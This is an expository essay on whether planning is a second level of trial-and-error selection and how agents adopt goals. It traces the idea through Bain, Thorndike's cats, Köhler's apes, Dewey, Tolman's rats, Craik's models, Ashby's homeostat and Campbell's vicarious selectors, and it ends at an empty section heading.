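# Planning as trial and error in thought, and where an agent's goals come from

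## Selection, planning and goals: the terms of the question

Planning is choosing an action by predicting what it would bring about. A person plans when they think of three ways to cross a river, foresee that two of them would end in the water, and walk to the bridge. Since the nineteenth century, some psychologists and philosophers have held that such thinking is trial and error in imagination, and that it resembles both natural selection and the learning of rewarded behaviour. The idea has roots in the work of the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell and the philosophers Karl Popper and Daniel Dennett developed its best-known modern versions. If they are right, planning is a second level of selection, on top of the selection that works through what actually happens to organisms and their behaviour.

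The idea matters for an old puzzle about goals. An evolving population has no goal, whereas the person at the river wants to be on the other bank. Somewhere between these two cases, outcomes that do not yet exist begin to guide behaviour. It is not obvious how this happens, or why some outcomes guide behaviour and others do not.

### Variation, a selector and retention

A selection process has three parts: variation, a selector and retention. Variation produces several candidates, such as versions of a gene, an action or an idea. The selector, which can be anything from a predator to a person's taste, determines which candidates persist. Retention means that those candidates have a lasting effect on what comes later.

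Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, give a more exact version of this scheme and illustrate it with peppered moths. Some moths in a wood are dark and some are light. Soot from coal-burning plants has blackened the trees, and birds hunt the moths. Dark moths fare better against the black bark, so they tend to leave more offspring, which inherit the dark colour. In the general scheme, the individuals in a set differ in whether they have some property P, and they live in an environment with a critical factor F. Because of F, having P causes an individual to benefit. Here P is dark colour and F is the darkness of the bark. The critical factor is easy to overlook. Darden and Cain imagine toads with tongues of different lengths. The long-tongued toads can reach insects farther away, but where insects are plentiful every toad eats enough, so a longer tongue brings no extra benefit.

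Conditioning fits the same scheme within one life. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes an animal that presses a lever, at first perhaps at random, gets food, and presses again because pressing has had good effects. The candidates are the animal's actions, the selector is reward or punishment, and what lasts is a changed disposition to act. This is instrumental conditioning, and from here on "conditioning" alone means only this kind. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, without trying out actions and keeping the ones that had good effects. Pavlov's dogs, for example, heard a bell before food arrived and came to respond to the bell as they did to the food. Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones could still learn in this way.

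For planning, he borrows an example from the psychologist Alex Taylor. Wind moves a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns only associations will expect fruit the next time it feels wind. An animal that learns from reward may happen to shake the branch, get fruit, and keep shaking branches. A third kind of animal sees the fruit fall and realises that it could move the branch itself. If it also considers jumping for the fruit, but foresees that the jump would fall short, it has considered two candidate actions and discarded one without performing either.

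To plan, an agent needs two things that the moth and the lever-presser do not. One is an internal model, which is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of an action it has not taken. The other is a standard for rating the predicted results as better or worse. This standard is the selector in planning, and it is inside the agent.

| | Natural selection | Conditioning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
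| What varies | Heritable traits in a population | Actions of one animal | Imagined actions |
| Selector | The environment, e.g. birds hunting against dark bark | Reward or punishment | The agent's own standard for rating predicted results |
| Consequences | Actual | Actual | Anticipated |
| What lasts | Genes, in later generations | A disposition to act | A plan, at least until the agent acts on it |
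| Price of a bad candidate | Early death or fewer offspring | Wasted effort or pain | The time it takes to imagine it |

Writers in this tradition call variation "blind" when nothing settles in advance which candidate will succeed. The candidates need not be random. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, illustrates this with a geometry puzzle. Someone who knows geometry will try sensible lines and ignore silly ones, but still cannot tell beforehand which sensible line will give the answer, so the attempts are blind to that extent.

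### Two levels, and whether planning belongs on either

Natural selection and conditioning both work through consequences that have already occurred, such as a bird eating or missing a moth, or food arriving or failing to arrive. This report calls both first-level selection, whether the process runs over generations or within a lifetime. Second-level selection is selection among imagined actions, based on the consequences the agent expects.

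Other writers count the levels differently. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), distinguishes three kinds of selection (of species, individual behaviour and cultures), Dennett has four kinds of creature, and Campbell has eleven levels by Cziko's count. These counts are conventions. The two-level count is convenient here because its boundary is the point where an outcome can make a difference before it happens.

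Whether planning is selection in more than a loose sense is disputed. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, require variation, replication and interaction with an environment. Candidates must be copied in some form, the copies must interact with the environment, and these two steps must alternate so that changes build up over many rounds. They argue that learning from reward meets these requirements. A single choice between jumping and shaking seems not to, since it has one round and no copying. Darden and Cain require less. They let "benefit" stand in for reproduction and mention that "election" might be a better name for theories without a reproductive step. Planning easily meets their criteria, though "election" may be the better name for it.

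Godfrey-Smith sets a condition that matters more for the origin of goals. For internal trial and error to count as variation and selection, the animal must have an internal "consequence-assessor", which accepts or rejects a candidate behaviour based on its expected result. Many animals use information to narrow down what they try first, and some writers treat any such filtering as internal trial and error. He disagrees, because even classical conditioning filters behaviour. He thinks his condition is demanding, and that it is not completely clear whether any animal besides humans meets it, though some mammals and birds might.

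Gabora (2013) raises a different objection, based on creative thought. One of her examples is Picasso's work on *Guernica*. Making one sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches do not compete under a common test the way moths in the same wood do. This seems right about a long creative project. It has much less force against the person at the river, who can hold three crossings in mind at once and compare them by a standard that does not change in the half-minute she needs. The comparison with selection is therefore most secure for choice among a few actions by a fixed standard, and it weakens as the standard begins to change.

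One reason to expect selection in thought is a general argument that Bickhard and Campbell (2003) make in *Variations in Variation and Selection*. Luck might explain why a process that could have gone many ways meets some criterion once, but it can hardly explain why the process does so regularly. Prior guidance might explain the regularity, but then the guidance fits the criterion, and that fit also needs explaining, again by luck or by earlier selection. They conclude that selection lies behind nearly every regular fit.

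The argument is good, but it places selection only "behind" a fit, somewhere in its history. It leaves open whether the act that displays the fit is itself a selection. Classical conditioning is an example. On Godfrey-Smith's account, natural selection produced the capacity, which then works by other means. A well-informed planner might likewise go straight to the right action without having rejected any alternatives. Experiments are needed to determine whether humans and animals really do generate candidates and reject some.

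### Three things called goals

The word "goal" is at least as slippery as "selection". Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates three uses of it.

Biologists often speak of the apparent purpose of a trait as if it were the organism's goal. For example, a biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha says that the bee does not really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. "Goal" here refers to evolutionary function, roughly the effect for which natural selection favoured the behaviour. He defends this way of talking so long as an organism's traits all serve its fitness, which they usually do. It fails for an ant that carries a certain liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep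 may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs a sheep to complete its life cycle, but the climb cannot be understood as serving a goal of the ant's own.

People also call the endpoint of a process its goal. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salmon reaches the stream where it hatched, and the human body keeps the water content of its blood steady. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to identify such processes by their outward behaviour: they reach the same end by different routes and compensate for disturbances. But a marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up and so have no endpoint to reach. Okasha doubts that all these processes have anything in common beyond the impression they make on human observers. If they do share something, he thinks it is most likely an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to cause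 the process.

In the remaining use, a goal is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about. Psychologists who study animals mean this when they call an action goal-directed. In one test, due to Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive to it. If the rat still presses the lever, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also requires that the animal's behaviour be sensitive to whether the action causes the outcome. Okasha thinks this is too strict a condition for having goals at all, and he may be right. But a planner has to meet it, because it cannot predict the results of its actions without some grasp of what they cause.

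An outcome is a projected goal only if the agent represents it beforehand and that representation guides its choice of action. Behaviour is poor evidence of whether an agent has such a goal. Portia spiders, for example, make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the terrain before they set off. Okasha follows the psychologist Louise Barrett in holding that the spider doesn't plan, but steers from moment to moment by whether it sees horizontal lines.

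The different uses can also pick out different things in the same animal. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with artificial light can show that constant light is the endpoint, but the behaviour evolved because of something else that goes along with light. The philosopher Larry Wright, whose example this is, thought it was a steady supply of oxygen; Okasha thinks it is more likely to be safety from predators.

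A projected goal can be instrumental, meaning that the agent has it because it serves another goal, or final, meaning that the agent has it for its own sake. The fruit-picker wants the branch to move because it wants the fruit to fall, and wants the fruit to fall because it wants to eat. Evolutionary biologists use a hierarchy that looks similar. According to Okasha, they treat survival and reproduction as the organism's overall goal, and food, mates and raising young as intermediate goals.

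Food can be a final goal in an animal's planning even though the appetite for food exists because it helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce. A hungry animal need not represent its own reproductive success at all, and its reasons may stop at eating. Where a goal came from does not settle its place in the agent's reasoning, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the appetite's origin that the animal eats in order to reproduce.

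### Projection and adoption

A theory of planning as selection would have to explain two things about goals. The first is projection, or how an agent can represent an outcome in advance and be guided by it, when the processes that produced the agent worked only through outcomes that had already occurred. The second is adoption, or what determines which of the outcomes an agent can imagine become its goals.

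To adopt a goal, an agent needs a standard for ranking the outcomes it predicts. An agent may foresee that shaking a branch will bring down fruit, that shaking it harder will break the branch, and that the noise will attract others. Its internal model predicts these outcomes but doesn't rank them. For instrumental goals, the agent ranks outcomes by how well they serve something it already wants. In an 1881 passage that Cziko reprints, the French philosopher Paul Souriau described this situation as one in which we know what conditions the solution has to meet but not which train of ideas will lead us to it.

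A planner must start with some standard that it did not get by planning. Final goals serve no further goal that an agent could use to choose among them. If the agent tried to choose them by imagining life with each one and picking the best, it would need a standard for judging which life was best, and that standard would already serve as a final goal. If it had chosen that standard by planning too, it would have needed another standard to choose it by.

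Bickhard and Campbell argue that guidance preceding a trial is either an accident or the product of earlier selection. If so, the planner's standard presumably comes from first-level selection, with natural selection producing hunger and pain and conditioning producing many acquired tastes. This stops the regress, but it also means that past consequences shaped the standard, so it may lead the agent astray when circumstances change, much as plankton that follow the light will follow a lamp.

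Some goals are harder to explain because neither past reward nor reproductive advantage accounts for them directly. People work for years on a proof that will bring them nothing, or help to build a cathedral that they will not live to see finished. Perhaps such goals derive indirectly from hunger, fear and the need for company, as means that people came to value as ends. Or perhaps people's standards change as they think, as with Gabora's artist, who judges each sketch by criteria that the previous one altered. In that case, explaining how people adopt these goals requires explaining what determines the changes.

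## Trial and error in action and in thought, 1859–1943

### How accidental movements become purposes

A young animal does not know which of its movements will bring it relief or pleasure, yet before long it acts to get what it wants. In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), Bain tried to explain this change without assuming a purpose at the start. According to Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, this book and Bain's earlier volume, *The Senses and the Intellect*, were together the standard British psychology text for almost half a century. For the second edition, in 1865, Bain considerably revised the chapters on how voluntary action begins, and the account below follows that revision.

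Bain claims that animals move spontaneously, before any feeling prompts them, and that pleasure raises an animal's energy while pain lowers it. A movement that happens to bring pleasure therefore grows stronger and continues, while one that happens to hurt dies away. After a few such coincidences, the animal associates the feeling with the movement, and then the feeling, or even the idea of it, calls up the right movement at once.

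One of Bain's examples is an animal in a confined space. It moves about at random until, by turning round, it finds an open door, and the relief keeps it moving that way. If it has to escape the same spot every day, the random attempts give way to what he calls "the one selected and appropriate movement". The Victorian Web treats this as an early statement of what psychologists later called the law of effect.

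Pain is a problem for this theory. If pain lowers energy, a trapped animal in pain should move less and so stay trapped. Bain answered that a sudden sharp pain can set off a burst of movement, and that relief, which is in effect a pleasure, then sustains whichever movement helps. He says an exhausted traveller would sit down by the road if fatigue alone governed him, but he keeps walking because of the idea of a better rest at the end of the journey.

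Bain used association to explain how the traveller can be motivated by a rest he has not yet had. An infant connects the sight of the breast with being fed, and begins to move towards it. A predator connects the look of its prey with eating, and learns which signs mean that it is getting closer. Those signs become pleasant in themselves and sustain the chase. The learner can attach a feeling to the wrong object because it was present at the time, but repetition tends to reveal which object really goes with the pleasure. On this account, an animal can anticipate a goal because it remembers earlier outcomes of the same kind.

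Bain also thought that people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means to something else. His examples are money and the formalities of business and science. He believed that the original ends all lie in the feelings that come with movement, sensation and emotion. In his view, pleasure and pain are the source of every goal, and association extends their influence to new objects. This explains the miser well, but it less obviously explains the cathedral builder, who has never experienced the finished building. Bain could say that other churches have given the builder pleasure and that he imagines this one from them.

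In *The Senses and the Intellect*, Bain also applied trial and error to thought. An inventor, he wrote, needs materials to combine, a clear sense of whether each attempt fits, and enough fascination with the subject to keep trying. The inventor is selecting among imagined candidates by a standard he already has. Bain's evidence was thin, since he relied on common observation and introspection. Young reports that Bain held to the end of his career that introspection was the supreme method of psychology.

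### Thorndike's cats

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike thought stories about clever animals were nearly worthless as evidence. He complained that dogs get lost all the time and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a famous anecdote. He published his own experiments in 1898. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) reprinted them with a more general theory.

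Thorndike put hungry cats, most of them less than a year old, one at a time into wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food outside in plain sight. A cat could open the door by a simple act such as clawing a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. He recorded how long each escape took and put the cat back for another trial. If a cat failed for long enough, he took it out without feeding it.

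Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything in reach. They paid little attention to the food and seemed to struggle because they were shut in. Eventually a paw caught the loop. One cat, number 12, took 160 seconds to first escape from the box with the loop at the front. Its next four escapes took 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and from the sixteenth trial on it never needed more than 10. Every cat that Thorndike tested with the loop, the button or the lever learned to escape, but five of the eight that faced a thumb latch never did.

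Thorndike took the gradual decline in escape times as evidence against reasoning. He argued that a cat that had worked out how the door opened would go straight to the loop on the next trial, so its times would drop suddenly and stay low. This argument is somewhat weak, because the speed of learning alone cannot show whether an animal has thought about what it is doing. Some of his own curves fell steeply, and with one string outside the box and with the lever, cats needed little more than a single success to learn the act. Thorndike attributed this to the simplicity of the act and how closely the cat attended to it.

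Better evidence comes from a box with no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike opened it himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, whenever it scratched itself. The cats learned to lick or scratch soon after he put them in, and over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue. They had learned which act came before release without any insight into why. Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, points out that the experiments look simple in textbooks but that a closer reading reveals multiple controls. The licking box, at least, functions as a control, because it gave the cats no mechanism to understand.

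Thorndike drew the law of effect from these results, and Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* quotes his statement of it. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, satisfaction strengthens the connection between the situation and the response it accompanies or closely follows, while discomfort weakens that connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

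Thorndike's law does not require the animal to know what its action will bring, whereas Bain had let the idea of a pleasure prompt an action. The cat acquires a link between the inside of the box and a movement of the paw. The food helps to form the link but is not part of it, so the cat could in principle claw the loop without any idea of food or freedom. This is first-level selection, in which movements the animal already makes are selected by their success. Some of these movements are inherited and others are carried over from earlier boxes.

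Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve. In his experiments, hunger and the dislike of confinement determined what satisfied the animal. For chicks, which were too delicate to starve, he used the dislike of being alone. He treated these as part of the animal's inherited nature. They select behaviour, but the animal doesn't need to represent them as outcomes, so they need not be projected goals.

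### Köhler's apes

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913, thought Thorndike's boxes were unfair because a cat can hardly understand a mechanism it cannot see. The objection applies to some boxes more than others, since in one version the string ran across the top in view of the cat, and in another it ran outside, out of sight. Köhler set tasks in which the animal could see everything it needed.

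*Without Miracles* describes several of these experiments. In one, Köhler hung a banana out of reach, and the chimpanzee could get it by moving a box underneath and climbing up. Almost all the animals managed this with one box, and one stacked as many as four. In another, the banana lay outside the cage and a stick lay inside. All the chimpanzees eventually raked in the fruit, but only two worked out how to join two rods when one was too short. The chimpanzees succeeded sooner when they could see the stick and the banana at the same time.

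Köhler was impressed by how chimpanzees solved problems. A chimpanzee would often stop, apparently to think, and then carry out the solution "as one continuous run, without a second's stop". He called this insight and described it as a reorganisation of what the animal perceives, so that it sees a stick lying in the cage as something to reach with. Bertrand Russell joked that animals studied by Americans rush about until they succeed by chance, while those studied by Germans sit still and think.

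Köhler also placed food behind a barrier, so that the animal had to move away from the food to reach it. Chimpanzees, dogs and children solved such problems. Chickens ran about and succeeded only when they happened to reach a place where they could see the way round. This task bears more closely on goals than the others. Attraction to food can explain why an animal walks towards it, but an animal that walks away from the food must also have learned that route or be treating the end of the barrier as an instrumental goal.

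We would expect a pause followed by a smooth performance if the ape had tried out several actions in its head and rejected all but one. But Köhler did not observe any rejecting. The ape might have thought of only one action, or remembered something it had once done with a stick in play. Köhler came to see that the word "insight" left the main question open. Writing later about a geometry problem, he asked what makes us draw the helpful line before we can know that it will help. *Without Miracles* answers with blind variation, in which the brain produces one reorganisation after another until it recognises one as leading to the solution. Insight would then be a case of selection, with the failures hidden from everyone but the solver, and perhaps from the solver too. This proposal is reasonable, but the apes' behaviour does not confirm it.

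Köhler supplied the banana, and the ape's appetite made getting it the final goal. The apes seem to have added instrumental goals, such as getting hold of a stick or moving a box.

### Dewey on deliberation

The American philosopher John Dewey gave trials in thought a much larger role. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he describes deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" of rival courses of action in imagination. It begins when habits and impulses conflict and the person stops acting. The person then imagines following each tendency in turn and sees what it would lead to. Dewey says the advantage of doing this in thought is that an imagined action, unlike a real one, can be taken back.

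He disagreed with the utilitarian view that a person deliberates by predicting the pleasures and pains of each course of action, adding them up and choosing the best total. He thought people are bad at predicting how they will feel and don't need to. They like or dislike the scene as they imagine it, and that present response guides them. Deliberation ends when they find a course that reconciles their competing tendencies well enough for them to act again.

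So for Dewey, the selector is the whole set of habits and impulses that the person brings to the decision, including many that come from the customs of their society. The goal that finally directs the action, which he calls an end-in-view, takes shape as the person deliberates, so in his view these habits and impulses do not amount to a settled goal from the start.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to accept a job in another city. She first thinks about the salary. Then she imagines an ordinary evening there, notices how much she dislikes the thought of being so far from her sister, and starts looking for a better-paid job near home. She formed this new goal while deliberating, because of what she imagined and how she reacted to it.

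Dewey's claim is convincing for ends as specific as finding a particular kind of job. The objection that she always wanted to live near her sister and merely found this out is partly right, since her reaction must have come from something already in her. But an attachment to a sister is not yet the aim of finding such a job, and before she deliberated, it conflicted with other things she cared about. Whether people can also deliberate their way to new final ends is harder to say, and later philosophers have argued about it at length.

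Dewey also explained where ends come from, and his account begins much like Bain's. People stumble on the consequences of what they do, like some of them, and from then on try to bring those about. In Dewey's example, people throw and shoot before they have any target, notice the results, and only then set up targets, which make the activity more interesting and more skilful. Unlike Bain, he thought an aim could matter because it gives direction and meaning to an activity already under way, without having to draw its attraction from remembered pleasure.

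This helps stop the regress of standards, because habits and impulses can make a person like or dislike an imagined outcome without being goals themselves.

### Rats that learned without food

To choose by expected results, animals must know something about results that nobody has rewarded them for learning. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, and his colleague C. H. Honzik provided evidence of such knowledge in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). Their maze had fourteen junctions, each with one path that led on and one that led to a dead end. Hungry rats ran it once a day, and Tolman and Honzik counted each entry into a dead end as an error.

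One group of rats found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and behaved much like the second. These rats found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth they made about as few errors as the first group.

If reward builds up the connection between a place and a turn, one meal should have had only a small effect. The rats got that meal after a single run, in which they were still entering dead ends, and the first group had needed many meals to perform as well. This suggests that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food and started to use it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

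Psychologists who thought learning required reward pointed out that the unfed rats had improved somewhat, so something must have rewarded them, perhaps being taken out of the maze. This might explain the slight improvement, but it does not explain the sudden drop in errors after the first meal unless reward also affects how much animals use what they have learned. Clark Hull, whose theory of learning relied on reward, eventually moved toward this view. In 1952 he treated the size of a reward as affecting motivation instead of habit strength, though he still held that a habit needs some reward to form.

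Latent learning separates knowledge from motivation, which Thorndike's law had treated together. By the tenth day, the rats in the third group knew a good deal about how to reach the end of the maze but had little reason to go there. They had already learned much of an internal model of the maze, and the food made one place in it worth reaching. The experiment does not show whether the rats compared routes before choosing, since a rat could have known the way and simply followed it.

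Tolman was readier than most behaviourists to speak of purpose. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he traced an animal's purposes to inherited appetites and aversions, such as hunger and fear. The animal learns which objects and places will satisfy them, and comes to seek these too. The final goals are therefore much the same as Thorndike's satisfiers, but Tolman's rat expects the food and acts on that expectation.

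### Hesitation at the choice point

Rats sometimes stop where a path divides and turn their heads one way and then the other before they move on. Karl Muenzinger, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and a colleague described this behaviour in 1931, and Muenzinger studied its relation to learning in a 1938 paper. He called the behaviour vicarious trial and error. The name implies that the rat is trying each path without running down it.

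Tolman took up the idea and studied it with a jumping stand. The rat sat on a small platform facing two doors of different shades. If it jumped at the correct door, the door gave way and the rat found food. The other door was locked, so the rat bumped into it and fell into a net. Tolman reports in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) that rats looked back and forth more when the shades were easy to tell apart than when they were hard to distinguish. This surprised him, since people comparing shades hesitate more when the shades are similar. The looking increased as the rats began to learn which door was correct, and declined once they had learned it.

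Tolman thought this was because a person in such an experiment has been told what to look for, whereas the rat has to discover it. When the shades are easy to tell apart, the rat notices sooner that shade matters and starts comparing the doors. This would also explain the later decline, because a rat that knows the answer no longer needs to compare them.

The pattern suggests that the hesitation is related to choosing and isn't just nervousness. But a rat that looks from a dark door to a light one is collecting information about the doors in front of it, and may not be imagining the jump or the food. "Vicarious trial and error" is therefore a hypothesis as well as a name for the head movements, and researchers could not test it by watching the rat's behavior alone. Decades later, recordings from the brains of rats at choice points gave them a better way to test it.

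In Tolman's experiments the goal was again food, and it was a goal because the rat was hungry. Looking back and forth could at most help the rat decide how to reach the food.

### Craik's small-scale model

None of these writers had explained how something in the head could represent an event that has not happened. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that thought works because the nervous system can run a small-scale model of reality.

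Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the process it imitates. It doesn't have to look like that process. His example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers whose movements combine in the same way as the influences on the tide, so an operator can turn a handle and read off the height of the water on a future date.

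Craik divides such prediction into three steps:

1. **Translation.** Someone turns an external process into words, numbers or other symbols. An engineer planning a bridge writes down the width of the river, the strength of the steel and the weight of the traffic.
2. **Inference.** From these symbols the engineer derives others by rules, and arrives at the load on each beam.
3. **Retranslation.** The engineer turns the result back into external events, by building the bridge to the design, or at least recognises that the result corresponds to events, as when a prediction comes true.

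Craik thought that brains do something similar. The sense organs turn events into patterns of nervous activity, and these patterns produce others, which can control the muscles. The comparison holds only if the nervous processes parallel outside events closely enough to predict them. These processes can go wrong, as a calculation can, but an error in the model does much less harm than a fallen bridge.

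An animal with such a model of the world, and of its own possible actions, can try out alternatives and judge which is best before it acts. The model gives second-level selection a mechanism. In 1943 this mechanism was a conjecture, since Craik could compare the brain with machines but had no direct evidence that nervous activity has the required structure. Still, he had shown that there is nothing mysterious about a future event guiding a present process, because the guidance comes from the model's output, which already exists.

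Craik said much less about what makes one alternative the best. A model only predicts outcomes, which the agent must then rank by what it wants, and Craik took those wants for granted.

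## Ashby and Campbell on selectors that stand in for the environment, 1952–1974

### A machine that rewires itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) described a machine called the homeostat in *Design for a Brain*. Unlike Craik's model, it makes no predictions but has a fixed standard, and it keeps changing its own connections until it meets that standard.

Ashby wanted to know why learning usually improves behaviour, even though nerve cells have no information about the world outside. His main example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby looked for a mechanical process that could produce such behaviour without anyone specifying it in advance.

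The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. These currents move the other magnets, which changes the currents they send back. With some settings the magnets settle at the centre and return there after a push, but with others a small push makes them swing outwards faster and faster.

A rotary switch in each unit controls the direction and strength of the incoming currents. Each switch has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. Ashby called these limits "critical states". A modern introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing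 system* describes the machine in terms of "essential variables", which must stay within certain bounds for the system to keep working. Body temperature is an example in animals.

In one demonstration Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection. The magnet ran out to the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new position happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked. The second reversal had restored the original wiring outside the switch, so the switch's original position would have worked too, but the machine had no memory and could not go straight back to it.

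He also tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. When he took the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because that combination suited the magnets as they were when tied together.

Ashby compared this process to natural selection. Successful organisms replace unsuccessful ones because the dead cannot breed. In the same way, stable arrangements replace unstable ones, which tend to destroy themselves. In the homeostat, the candidates are switch positions and the selector is the 45-degree limit. A position is retained only in the sense that the switch stops moving.

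The magnets reach the same place from many starting points and compensate for disturbances, which is much of what Nagel looked for in a goal-directed process. But nothing in the machine represents the centre before the magnets get there, so it has an endpoint but no projected goal. The machine also has no part in setting its limits, which Ashby chose. In an animal, natural selection would have to set them. Ashby explains inborn reflexes this way, since animals that could not cough to clear the windpipe were less likely to survive.

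The homeostat starts to correct an error only after the error has grown large enough to set its switches moving. Ashby imagines one flying an aeroplane with its controls connected the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would roll the plane further and further until it crashed. The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but its switches would then start moving and eventually find a connection that levelled the plane. This is an advantage, though a plane near the ground might crash before the search ended. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, reports from a simulation of the device that the search takes longer in larger machines. This is to be expected, since each extra unit with a 25-position switch multiplies the number of combinations by 25.

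### Campbell's substitutes for trial and error

An animal would do better if it could try out actions without risking its body and reject the bad ones without dying. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who had studied under Tolman at Berkeley, thought that evolution had produced many substitutes for risky trials and fatal errors. He developed the idea in *Perception as Substitute Trial and Error* (1956), a 1960 paper on creative thought and a long essay of 1974. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the 1974 essay introduced that term for the study of knowledge as a product of evolution, though Campbell refused to be called the founder of the field.

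His last essay, which the journal *Evolution and Cognition* (1997) published after his death, restates the 1960 theory as three claims:

1. Every real gain in knowledge, and every improvement in a system's fit to its environment, depends on blind variation and selective retention.
2. Many processes shorten this search, but they contain knowledge about the environment that earlier blind variation and selection produced.
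3. These shortcuts also work by blind variation and selection themselves, using some substitute for moving about or for living and dying.

Campbell argues that existing knowledge can guide a search only so far, and that beyond that point the search must be blind. An animal or a scientist who could foresee a discovery completely would already have made it. To go beyond what they know, they must try something without knowing whether it will work, and successful attempts are as blind in origin as failures.

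Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for an internal standard that does some of the environment's selecting. He arranged the processes that use these selectors in a hierarchy, starting with organisms that have almost none. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, changes direction when it meets something harmful and keeps doing so until its surroundings suit it. Campbell's 1974 essay puts Ashby's homeostat at the same level because neither the paramecium nor the homeostat stores a solution for next time.

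Conditioning adds memory and a more useful standard than survival, since Thorndike's cat can claw the wrong part of the box without dying. Richerson and Boyd, who study cultural evolution, explain why learning from reward usually helps (quoted in *Evolution and Cognition*). They say natural selection has arranged the sensations of reward and punishment so that learning favours behaviour that helps animals survive and reproduce.

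The senses can also spare an animal the movement. A blind man's cane meets the kerb before his foot does. A bat sends out cries without knowing what is in front of it, and learns from the echoes where it can't fly. Campbell thought vision belongs with these cases. This is harder to accept, since the eye sends nothing out to explore the room. Bickhard and Campbell concede there is less agreement about vision than about learning without vision.

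Thought comes higher still, and Campbell's 1974 essay divides it into two levels. At the first, an animal looks at the problem and tries out movements in its head, as Campbell believed Köhler's apes did. At the second, memory supplies the scene, so a person can sit at home and consider three ways across a river. At both levels the trials are imaginary and an internal criterion replaces the real result, so someone who pictures a rotten log breaking can reject that crossing without trying it.

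Campbell called this arrangement a nested hierarchy because the selectors are products of selection. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that a selector retained by an earlier process can itself vary and be selected by another selector. A walker rejects the log because she expects the fall to hurt. She inherited pain as a standard because her ancestors' injuries affected how many children they left.

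Campbell once applied the word "knowledge" even to the adapted shape of an animal's body, but in his last years he used it only for the selectors that stand in for the environment, such as perception and thought.

### Standards that mislead

A stand-in is useful only while it correlates with what it stands in for. Campbell argues that natural selection would have weeded out eyes that regularly produced dangerous mistakes, but that this gives us reason to trust our eyes only in the kind of environment where they evolved. The same is true of pain. It usually comes with damage to the body, so an animal that avoids pain also avoids much of the damage. But pain can mislead us with technology our ancestors didn't have. A dentist's drill hurts while it saves the tooth, and a person can receive a fatal dose of X-rays without feeling any pain at the time.

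Taste shows how one standard can correct another. Rats like sweet things, which in nature often contain sugar, and they will drink water sweetened with saccharin even though it provides no energy. The psychologist John Garcia (1981) describes experiments in which he and his colleagues let rats drink sweet water and later injected them with a drug that made them ill. The rats came to dislike the taste. Delaying the injection by up to half an hour made little difference, although many psychologists had thought that animals learn from a punishment only if it follows at once. In another experiment, rats that lacked the vitamin thiamine were given some after drinking saccharin water, and from then on they drank more saccharin water.

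So the rat selects what to drink by sweetness, and the after-effects of drinking change how much it likes that particular sweetness. These two standards form a small nested hierarchy. The correcting standard can also mislead, since the injection had caused the illness and the water was harmless. Outside the laboratory, though, recent food or drink is a reasonable thing to suspect when an animal falls ill.

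These cases help explain how an animal adopts goals, including how it can come to want something that does it no good and how its wants can change without any planning.

Campbell is less clear about what makes something a stand-in. *The Organization of Knowledge*, a paper on his theory, argues that this must be explained by how the stand-in regulates an animal's behaviour and internal state, and that a history of selection alone cannot explain it.

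Reddened skin accompanies a burn about as reliably as pain does, but only pain stands in for the environment, because it makes the animal pull its paw away.

### Whether thought is blind

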